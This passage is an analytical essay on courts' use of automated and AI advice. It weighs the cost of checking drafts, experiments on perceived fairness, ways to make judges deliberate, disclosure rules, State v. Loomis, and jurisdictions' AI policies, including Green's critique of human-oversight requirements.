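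However, better drafts do not make checking any quicker. In the example, checking every draft takes 850 hours more than signing them all unread and catches 30 errors, or one for every 28 hours of work. If the tool improved until only 4 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, the same 850 hours would catch 3 errors, or one for every 283 hours. Few courts would keep checking at that rate, and they could not justify it by the error count, because a judge who signed every draft unread would then make fewer mistakes than she does alone. Anyone who still wanted her to read the files would have to argue, with Fuller, that the parties are entitled to have her read them whatever the error rate.

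As a compromise, the judge could fully check 100 drafts chosen at random and sign the other 900 unread. That would take 135 hours, and at the original error rate she would find about three of the 40 errors, though by chance she could easily find one or six. The court would learn roughly how often its drafts are wrong, and over several years it could learn which kinds of case need a full check. But the other 37 errors would stand, and a party whose file fell outside the sample would get no benefit from the check.

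## Whether people accept decisions made with automated advice

A party may think the court treated her fairly even if the judge signed the ruling without reading it. She has little to go on besides how the hearing went, how the judge spoke to her and what the written reasons say. Psychologists have studied such impressions of fairness for decades. More recently, researchers have tested how they change when a machine does some or all of the judge's work.

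### What people look for in a court

Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, traces this research to laboratory studies by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They compared adversarial trials, where the parties control the presentation of evidence and arguments, with inquisitorial ones, where the parties have less control. Participants thought the adversarial procedure led to fairer results, whether they won or lost. Later studies of real trials and hearings found that people who consider a procedure fair are more willing to accept and obey the decision.

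Losing still makes people unhappy. But according to Lopes, people who lose in a procedure they consider fair don't turn that unhappiness against the judge or the law. The American psychologist Tom Tyler explained this with four things that people expect from an authority:

- **Voice:** they can present their evidence and their side of the story, even if it is unlikely to change the result.
- **Neutrality:** the authority decides consistently, from facts, and without prejudice.
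- **Respect:** it treats them politely and as full members of society.
- **Trustworthy motives:** it is trying to be fair to them.

A tool could most easily strengthen neutrality. The PSA gives the same points to everyone with the same record, but that advantage disappears if people think the police data behind the points are biased. A tool could weaken voice if its recommendation seems to settle the matter before the lawyer has spoken. Trust in motives is even harder to maintain, because a formula has no motives and a judge who reads out its recommendation gives little sign of her own. The effect on respect depends on whether the judge uses the time she saves to listen to people or to hear more cases.

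Lopes argues that AI can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging does not. That may be so, but a judge who has to hear forty cases in a morning can fail to listen or be polite without using automated tools.

### A human judge or an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,710 people each read one story about a man who sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could work out how much each factor had counted. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

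Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided than when a human judge did. In the second experiment, which used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Neither increase was detectably larger for the human judge than for the algorithm.

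People rated an algorithm that heard John and decided in a way he could follow about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. The comparison favors the algorithm, because people would again rate the human judge fairer if that judge also did both. It is more reasonable for places where people get no hearing now, such as the four Utah counties where a judge sets release terms alone.

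In the hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. It is surprising that this hearing helped at all if people think being heard means being understood by another person.

The researchers also estimated how much of the gap came from particular beliefs about the algorithm. Participants' beliefs that it was less accurate and less thorough accounted for 29% and 27% of the gap. Doubts about whether it had understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had been able to give his views accounted for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the resistance could fade once people saw evidence that a program was accurate. But the estimates are reliable only if no unmeasured attitude affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes machines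 may give one low ratings for both accuracy and fairness, and evidence of accuracy would not change that person's mind.

In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Vos would expect that order because he thinks people will accept machine decisions in small disputes first, but the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance. The kind of case had a much larger effect on the ratings themselves. When a human decided, people rated the refund procedure 1.4 points less fair than the sentencing procedure, perhaps because the story made John's complaint about the camera sound justified.

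### A judge who uses a tool

Courts mostly plan to use automated tools to advise judges rather than replace them. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) had 1,800 Americans read about a judge's decision, half about bail and half about sentencing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for procedural justice was 3.44 when the judge relied entirely on expertise, 3.35 when the judge also used an AI tool, and 3.21 when the judge relied entirely on the tool. The ratings for legitimacy fell in the same order, from 3.32 to 3.24 to 3.14.

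Using the tool as an aid lowered the judge's procedural justice ratings only slightly. A randomly chosen person who read about the judge without a tool would give a higher rating than one who read about the judge who used it as an aid about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool made no difference. The effect may be small partly because most of the questions asked about judges in general, and a single story is unlikely to change that opinion much. Participants also chose words to describe what they had read, such as "honesty" or "biased". Positive words outnumbered negative ones by 7.2 for the judge without a tool, 5.6 for the judge who used one as an aid, and 1.4 for the judge who relied on it entirely.

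*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found that human review removed the fairness penalty for algorithmic decisions for most people. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The review was either thorough or brief, according to the University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk of the same title (2026), and even the brief review closed the gap. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Participants rated AI judges as less fair, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much as they viewed human ones.

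| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm alone, compared with a human alone | Human with a tool, compared with a human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2022, bail only | 5,086 | 0.58 lower out of 7 | Not tested |
| Fine and colleagues, procedural justice | 1,800 | 0.23 lower out of 5 (judge relies entirely on AI) | 0.09 lower out of 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 7,651 | Less fair | No gap for most groups |

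The small penalty in the experiment by Fine and colleagues may come from the wording. Their judge refers to an AI tool but also takes expertise into account, which makes the tool sound like the starting point. The wording in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues made it clear that the final decision was the human's.

These results provide little evidence about how people would react to language models. Fine and colleagues described the software only as an "AI tool", so participants could have pictured anything from a risk score to a chatbot. People might react more strongly if they learned that software had written the reasons addressed to them, or they might not care as long as the judge had signed those reasons.

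Surveys that ask about AI in general find more pessimism. Law360's *Judges On AI* describes a National Center for State Courts poll of 1,000 registered voters, published in December 2025. Given two statements, 51% chose the one saying AI will hurt state courts, partly by adding mistakes that "judges and staff can't always catch". Many people therefore doubt that a human check works, even though participants in the experiments found it reassuring.

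### Which part of the work the machine does

People also think automation suits some of a judge's tasks better than others. In a 2021 survey, 269 Lithuanians said how much automation would lead to the fairest verdicts at four stages of a case: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying the decision out, for example by writing it up. For gathering information, 40% chose a middle level of automation. For each of the later stages, 17–21% chose a middle level, and the most popular answer was a low level. Lawyers were warier than other people of automating the last stage. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through legal news sites and Facebook groups, so the percentages don't describe Lithuanians in general.

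In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people to rate the fairness of decisions in stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated fully automated decisions as the least fair, but they also had some doubts about purely human ones. They gave better ratings to decisions that combined the two, with humans playing a large part.

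Both results support dividing the work by task, as the English courts intend to do. But people seem most comfortable with automation at the stage where its mistakes, such as a missing hospital letter, are hardest to see.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2026) found that giving reasons also raised perceived fairness if the reasons were specific enough to the person concerned. They tested this with 4,250 people, using stories about university admissions, daycare places and the placement of refugees. A language model can easily produce specific reasons, so a court could gain this benefit even if the reasons had nothing to do with the decision.

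### Race, age and experience of courts

People who expect judges to be prejudiced might prefer an AI judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority group did. Overall, participants still preferred human judges.

Fine and colleagues similarly report in their abstract that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-assisted decisions than white and Hispanic participants did. Their detailed results give this less support. Black participants gave slightly higher ratings across all the stories combined, including those without AI. The tool's effect did not differ significantly by race, except in a more complicated pattern that varied between bail and sentencing. The higher ratings are also odd, because the paper cites surveys in which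 Black Americans trust the courts less than white Americans do. Black Americans who take paid online surveys may not share that distrust.

*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an earlier NJB summary of the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reports that the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. Yet adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants and only partly for Black liberals. Knowing that a judge has the final say probably does little to reassure people who expect her to be biased.

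There is less evidence on age and experience of courts. In the Lithuanian survey, answers differed by age, but not noticeably by whether people had been to court.

### The cost of waiting

In John Smith's story, the human judge is always available, so choosing her over the algorithm involves no delay. Real claimants have to wait for a human judge, and a court that wants to know which arrangement they would accept should include that wait in the story. One group could read about a judge who decides a small claim after 41 weeks, another about a judge who decides it after ten weeks with a tool's help, and a third about a program that decides it the same day.

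In the second experiment in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, removing the hearing lowered the human judge's rating by about 0.36 points. As a rough estimate, an overloaded court that starts deciding cases on paper could lose more than half as much perceived fairness as it would by replacing the judge with an algorithm. A tool that saved enough time to keep the hearing might leave the court looking fairer, even after the small penalty that Fine and colleagues found.

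Delay can affect several of Tyler's four expectations, although speed is not one of them. A woman who waits most of a year to argue about £800 has no voice during that time and may well conclude that the court does not take her seriously. Studies of real hearings also leave out people who gave up before they got one. If the wait drives away the people angriest about it, these studies will make a slow court look more popular than it is.

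A fairness rating may not predict what someone would choose. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, yet they viewed human decisions more favourably. A claimant might likewise rate a human judge as fairer and still choose a machine that could answer today.

### What short stories can show

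Random assignment helps these experiments isolate the effect of a single change. If two groups read the same story except for the word "algorithm", that word probably explains the difference in their ratings. It is much less clear that the difference would be the same for someone facing jail.

In both experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, about a fifth of participants could not correctly say afterwards whether John got a hearing. A real defendant would remember, so the true effect of a hearing could be larger than 0.29 points. John also lost in every version, so the experiments don't cover people who win.

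People may answer differently when they have something at stake. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), participants played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund or break the rules and face a penalty. Players who had broken the rules badly preferred to be punished by an algorithm when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. They rated human and algorithmic penalties as about equally fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer. This fits the idea that people value a judge's freedom to show mercy more than the fact that the judge is human. In *Ruled by robots*, participants' ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and their ideas of fairness, so procedure may matter less to a losing party than to someone reading about another person's case.

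Opinions may also shift as tools become familiar. In a 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use a formula to assess people up for parole, and 56% did not. Chen and colleagues collected the data for their first paper in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. People who now use a language model every day may trust it more, or they may trust it less because they have seen it make things up. An experiment measures acceptance at one moment, so it may not show how people will feel about a tool over the years a court uses it.

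### Whether acceptance settles the matter

There is a good case for making judges' use of automated advice depend on whether the public accepts it. Courts rely on most people obeying their orders without force, and Chen and colleagues warned in 2022 that robot judges might save money but lead more people to disobey. Courts also exist for the people who use them. If most of them would knowingly choose a quick decision made with a tool, a lawyer who insists on slow deliberation to protect their dignity is overriding their judgment of their own interests.

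But people can accept an unfair procedure. Suppose a judge spends one minute on each recommendation, and the tool regularly mistakes people who were in hospital for people who ran away. The 2026 results suggest that the public would consider this about as fair as a careful human decision. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing" because a token human check can make a flawed automated process look legitimate.

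Participants who read about a brief review were reassured by it, even though they knew how little the judge had done. But they did not know what a longer review would have found, and they might have changed their minds if the story had included the hospital letter. A court that wants informed acceptance would therefore have to find its errors and publish them along with its procedure.

People can also reject a procedure that is fair. In the 2022 experiments, the algorithm had the same information about John as the human judge and a reputation for high accuracy, but participants still rated it lower. They were probably mistaken if a fair procedure is just one that reliably gets the right result and treats everyone alike. But if Fuller was right that a party is entitled to a person who must listen, they may have noticed a real loss. More ratings can't settle whether the participants were wrong,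 because answering that first requires an account of fairness.

Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that legal legitimacy requires both normative correctness and social acceptance. This is more convincing than relying on either alone. A court has good reason to hesitate to adopt an accurate tool that most people consider unfair, since they may resist the court's orders or stop bringing claims. Even if a tool is popular, someone still needs to check how often it is wrong and whom its errors harm. An average rating also does little to justify the tool to the Black liberals whom the human reviewer only partly reassured, because the court's orders bind them as much as anyone else.

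## Whether judges can be made to deliberate

A court can order a judge to think for herself about automated advice, but nobody in the courtroom can see whether she has. Psychologists know something about what makes people stop and think, but they have rarely tested it on judges. Most of the rules courts have written for AI rely on the judge's own sense of duty.

### Quick answers from judges

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) describe giving trial judges at a conference in Florida three questions that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the judges had to work out the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

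Of the 252 judges who answered all three questions, 28% got the price of the ball right and 69% said 10 cents. They averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, and 31% got none right. Students at Harvard averaged 1.43 and students at the University of Michigan 1.18, so the judges did about as well as other educated people. Years on the bench made no detectable difference.

Judges who said 10 cents were also surer of themselves, so they had little reason to check their answers. On average they expected 91% of their colleagues to get the question right, while judges who answered correctly expected 65% to.

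These puzzles have little to do with law, but the researchers had found similar mistakes in a legal problem. They told federal magistrate judges about a man hit by a barrel that fell while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse, and asked how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident. In the problem, workers fasten 1 barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly fastened barrel falls 90% of the time, and a properly fastened one falls 1% of the time. Among 100,000 barrels, 100 are carelessly fastened and 90 of those fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 fall. Carelessness therefore explains 90 of the 1,089 falls, or about 8%. Only about 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%.

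Judges could misread a risk score in the same way. Even if most people who are rearrested had high scores, most people with high scores may not be rearrested.

Guthrie and colleagues think courts should give judges more time, but their test did not vary how much time judges had. The Florida judges had about 15 minutes for a five-item questionnaire and worked in silence, and most of their answers were still wrong. The researchers concede that judges may well take more care over a real case. Still, the result suggests that a judge with spare time will not necessarily use it to question her first impression.

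Better evidence on caseload comes from the American appeal courts. In 2002 the US government sped up its internal immigration appeals, and many of the people who lost took their cases to the federal courts, especially those covering New York and California. Bert Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) reports that these courts then overturned fewer lower-court decisions in ordinary civil cases, which were unrelated to immigration. The likely explanation is that busier judges looked less hard for mistakes. The study can't show that their decisions got worse, because some of the reversals in quieter years may have been wrong.

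### Forcing people to think

Judges are hard to recruit for experiments, so Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 online workers instead. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions.

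| When the AI's suggestion was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs raised correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations and cut reliance on the mistake by 0.36. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But people who had no AI still did much better on these meals.

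Across all the meals, the forcing designs barely changed accuracy. Participants who had the AI chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% without them, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. Since the forced group did much better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, it must have done slightly worse when the suggestion was correct, by roughly 5 percentage points. A court would therefore gain most from such a design where its tool is often wrong or where following a mistake is especially harmful.

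Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for the simpler ones. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This should worry any court that chooses its tools by asking judges which ones they want to keep, as Quebec's Superior Court did in its trial.

People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more. When the suggestion was wrong, their success rate on the whole task, including choosing a replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. The others' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Judges might resemble the first group, but the Florida results give little reason to count on it.

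Explanations alone may not help judges much. Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed state judges how a Public Safety Assessment result would change if a defendant's record were different. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, and ignored them once they understood.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Deciding first would fit easily into a bail hearing. The judge would enter a provisional order before the system displayed the PSA's recommendation, and she could then keep the order or change it. The recommendation could not anchor her first view of the case. The court would also gain a record of what she would have ordered without the tool. If she changed 12 orders out of 100, and 10 of those went from a signature bond to cash bail, someone could read the 10 files and ask whether the recommendation had given her any new information.

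Having a judge enter her own order before she sees the recommendation won't help if she enters anything just to reach the recommendation and then copies it. She may also grow attached to her first answer and dismiss good advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better when they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, but in their own experiment, deciding first did not clearly work better than a 30-second wait.

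The method works poorly for summaries and drafts, because a judge uses them to reach a decision. To decide before opening a draft, she would have to read the file herself, so the tool would save her little time. Birss also decides first, then asks a chatbot to check his finished judgments. This gives the tool less chance to influence the result, but also less chance to correct it.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

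Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made agreeing easier. A court could remove that imbalance by asking for a one-sentence reason either way. Guthrie and colleagues think writing can lead a judge to test her first impression. When there is no time to write, they suggest that she state her reasons before announcing the ruling, while she can still change her mind.

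The research they cite on giving reasons is mixed. It made people worse at guessing which advertisement others would prefer, but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. Guthrie and colleagues suspect that most legal decisions are more like the second task. Judging a witness's honesty may be an exception, since a judge's impression in the courtroom could be more accurate than one she forms in her office days later. (It could also be less accurate, if the witness is attractive and she has not noticed the effect on her.)

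Requiring judges to give reasons doesn't make them deliberate if they learn to repeat one sentence in every case. "Having considered all the circumstances, I set cash bail" takes three seconds to say, and a language model could supply a more specific reason in about the same time. A stricter rule would require the judge to name a fact that the tool had not used, such as the defendant's job or a hospital letter, and explain how it affected the order. That is harder to fake, but a Utah judge who has only the charges and a paragraph from an officer may have no such fact to name.

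### Withholding some of the advice

A court could also hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did for its trial, but make the practice permanent. Judges would stay in the habit of deciding without the advice, and the court would learn how much it changes their orders.

A court would need many cases to measure how the tool's advice affects its judges. Suppose the advice raises judges' agreement with the tool from 70% to 76%, as in Dane County. If the court hides the advice in half its cases, it needs about 1,700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If it hides the advice in one case in ten, it needs about 5,000. A large city could manage that, but a small county would wait years, and hardly any court could measure the effect on a single judge.

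Hiding the recommendation from judges would harm some defendants. In Utah, about 8 in every 100 people with a favourable PSA recommendation missed out on release without cash bail because the judge did not see it. This is hard to defend if the court believes its tool is good, and a court that has doubts should perhaps not be using the tool at all. The best justification is that the court does not yet know whether the tool is good. The comparison is also imperfect, because the PSA's points are public and an experienced judge can often guess the hidden recommendation.

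Giving judges regular feedback would be cheaper. Guthrie and colleagues contrast judges with tennis players, who see at once where the ball lands. A judge who releases a defendant may never learn whether he came back to court. Because of the selective labels problem, though, feedback could show a judge only the cases where she was too lenient, so a conscientious judge who learned from it might simply become harsher.

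### Fewer cases in a day

Suppose a judge hears 40 bail cases in a three-hour morning, or one every four and a half minutes. Limiting her to 18 cases would give her 10 minutes for each. The other 22 defendants would need another judge or another day, and those who waited in custody for another day would spend an extra night in jail. Guthrie and colleagues support appointing more judges but warn that it would be expensive and might attract new cases, much as new roads attract traffic.

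A daily limit also doesn't ensure that the judge uses the time, since she could finish the 18 cases by eleven o'clock. A limit based on the number of cases treats a shoplifting charge and a disputed allegation of violence as equal work.

Guthrie and colleagues also propose the less costly step of reducing the number of rulings judges make on the spot. Lawyers could raise important disputes about evidence before the trial, and the judge could take a recess to read their arguments before ruling. A bail court could adapt this by having the judge return in the afternoon to the cases in which her provisional order differed from the tool's advice. If that happened in 10 cases out of 40, spending another 10 minutes on each would take her under two hours. She would still miss any mistake that she and the tool had both made.

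### Telling the parties

Disclosure lets the people with the strongest interest in checking do some of it themselves. The Philippine Supreme Court has adopted detailed disclosure rules, according to the Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case?* (2026). Anyone who uses an AI tool must explain in plain language which tool they used, what they used it for, how far they relied on it and how much control a human kept. They must also state that they have preserved the output. The Council of Europe has also published guidelines under which courts must be open about using generative AI to draft decisions.

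The timing of the notice matters more than its length. If the man who missed his court date because he was in hospital reads the summary before the judge decides, he will see at once that it leaves out his letter. A line at the end of the judgment disclosing that a tool helped with summarising comes too late and does not show him what the summary left out. Even an early notice does little for someone who has no lawyer and does not know which omissions matter.

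Judges also have a motive to disclose as little as possible, because people rate a judge who uses a tool as slightly less fair. Some courts may respond by attaching the same notice to every judgment, which few people will read. The Philippine duty to preserve the output could be more useful than the notice, since an appeal court could compare the tool's draft with the judgment. Identical texts would give the losing party a reason to ask whether the judge had thought about the case, though they would not prove that the judge had failed to.

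### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on automated advice relies on warnings. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company behind it kept its method secret.

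In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders unfairly.

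The court was partly reassured because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but the anchoring experiments suggest that he couldn't have known. A judge who has seen "high risk" can't sentence the man as if she had not. The duty to give independent reasons has the same weakness, since most criminal files contain enough bad facts to support a sentence that the score influenced. If the sentencing judge had settled on a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, it could have been compared with the one he imposed.

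A warning also helps only if the reader knows how to act on it. A judge who learns that a score may be unfair to minority offenders still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Ignoring the score, adjusting it by guesswork and using it unchanged are all consistent with the warning.

### What the rules allow at each stage

Newer rules deal mainly with language models. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits the courts of England and Wales to a "cautious but positive" approach. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a steering group led by the judge responsible for AI must assess each new product or use before it can proceed. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. This protects confidential files,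 but the tools can't look up online whether a case exists, so judges have to check the tools' citations elsewhere.

Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted joint guidelines in 2026, Global News reports. Morocco's judicial council has issued a circular that applies until the country has its own judicial AI system, according to iAfrica.

The EU's AI Act covers more tools and leaves the choice of tasks largely to the courts. It treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments, fall outside that category. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and a court must assign that oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The National Law Review's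 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply to court systems from 2 December 2027.

| | Research | Evidence | Drafting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (*Loomis*, risk scores only) | Not covered | Scores allowed, with warnings | Judge must give independent reasons | Score can't decide prison or its length |
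| England and Wales | Guidance advises against it | Pilots of summaries and chronologies; judge must assess the evidence | Judge must verify and approve every output | AI can't decide |
| Quebec | Finding information in specified sources | AI can't assess it | Correcting or translating the judge's own text | AI can't decide |
| Morocco | Allowed if checked against official sources | Summaries allowed | Translation and other preparatory tasks | AI can't decide |
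| EU AI Act | Allowed with oversight | Allowed with oversight | Allowed with oversight | Final decision must stay with a human |

Everyone agrees that the judge must decide the outcome, but a judge who signed 1,000 recommendations unread would still satisfy the last column, because formally she decided each case. The differences that could affect her work are in the earlier columns. A Quebec judge is not allowed to let a model write her reasons, however carefully she checks them, whereas the English approach depends much more on that check.

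Quebec's permission to correct text with AI also covers little judicial writing for now. Judges there should not give any AI tool a draft judgment or notes on a current case until the courts approve a secure tool, which they have not yet done.

Quebec's guidelines also forbid any use that has the "effect or purpose" of determining the outcome. A judge knows her own purpose but may not know the effect, especially if a search tool missed a document and she never learned that it existed.

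Courts differ widely on whether AI may inform bail decisions. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the high court has barred AI from bail and sentencing considerations, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. A judge there could presumably not use an AI version of the PSA even if she reviewed every score. The NCSC TRI Consortium's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) would let American courts use AI to predict risk before trial if a human meaningfully reviews the result and makes the decision. The same principles rule out automated decisions about incarceration. Because the review must be meaningful, a permitted use of a risk score becomes a forbidden one if the judge stops reading the files, even if the software hasn't changed.

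Some courts rely on training. New York's interim policy requires it for judges and for staff with computer access, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. American guidelines described in ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI* specifically warn judges about automation bias. Training is worthwhile, but Buçinca and colleagues point to medical research in which checklists and pauses at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Judges may not remember a course when they are hearing cases months later.

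### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that put a person in charge of an algorithm's output. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies make a doubtful tool look safe. A government can justify adopting the tool by saying that a human will catch its mistakes, and when the human misses one, she gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the tool.

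*Loomis* fits this description closely. The court dealt with its serious doubts about COMPAS by telling judges about them. Wisconsin could then keep using a secret formula, and each judge became responsible for not relying on it too much.

The same complaint applies to the English statement, under which the judge "remains fully accountable" for every output, whether or not she has time to check it. Green proposes that a public body justify a tool before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit that justification to public review. England has part of this, because a steering group must approve tools in advance. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judiciary as saying that its pilots tested "the degree of human checking required". If the judiciary published those results, outsiders could judge whether a busy court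 can do that much checking. Quebec's ban on machine-written reasons answers Green's complaint more directly, because it does not depend on a judge supervising a draft well.

Defenders of oversight can reply that judges are better placed to oversee an algorithm than most of the officials Green has in mind, since the law protects their jobs and they often reject advice. They can also point to the mid-Atlantic city, where the best tenth of bail judges beat the algorithm, as evidence that useful oversight is possible. But that result is a reason to find out which judges can do it, and the Dane County trial found no sign that seeing the PSA improved decisions.

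A more practical reply is that judges will use these tools whether or not anyone has approved them. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* describes South African judges using AI while their leaders are still finishing a policy. A rule that makes the judge responsible at least gives the losing party something to cite and a disciplinary body a standard to apply. India's Supreme Court, for example, has warned that a decision based on fake judgments would amount to misconduct. This reply works well for chatbots that judges can open on their own phones, but it is much weaker for a tool like COMPAS, which judges see only because the state bought it.

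Someone who accepts the responsibility argument may also value a named judge even if she catches few errors, because the parties can ask her to explain her decision. Green could agree and still object to presenting her as a safeguard against mistakes. A court could meet that objection by keeping the judge but dropping the claim that she guards against mistakes until it had evidence, for example from cases in which it had withheld the advice.

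### Whether judges follow the rules

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from failures that somebody noticed. In New Jersey, Judge Neals's intern did research with ChatGPT even though the judge's chambers already prohibited it. In India, the Supreme Court issued its warning after a trial court cited invented judgments in an order. Such incidents show that rules sometimes fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the judgments in which a judge used a tool and checked its output properly.

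They also reveal only the breaches that leave a trace. A judge who approves an accurate-looking summary without opening the file breaks the English rule just as clearly but leaves no trace.

Even an honest attempt to verify a citation can go wrong. In *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case from January 2025, lawyers cited nine authorities, only two of which existed. ITWeb reports that Judge Bezuidenhout asked ChatGPT about one of the doubtful citations as an experiment, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the case was real and relevant. Current tools may do better, but checking one chatbot by asking another does not meet the requirement in Morocco's circular to compare every reference with an official source.

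Courts could get better evidence of whether judges deliberate by using the systems that display recommendations. These systems can also record whether a judge opened the file, how long she kept it open and whether she changed the draft. The records would show when a judge approves 1,000 cases in an afternoon, but not when she leaves each file open without reading it. They would also let court managers monitor how judges work, and a government that wanted quicker decisions could use them to press slow judges to hurry. Any court that keeps these records would therefore need to decide first who may see them.
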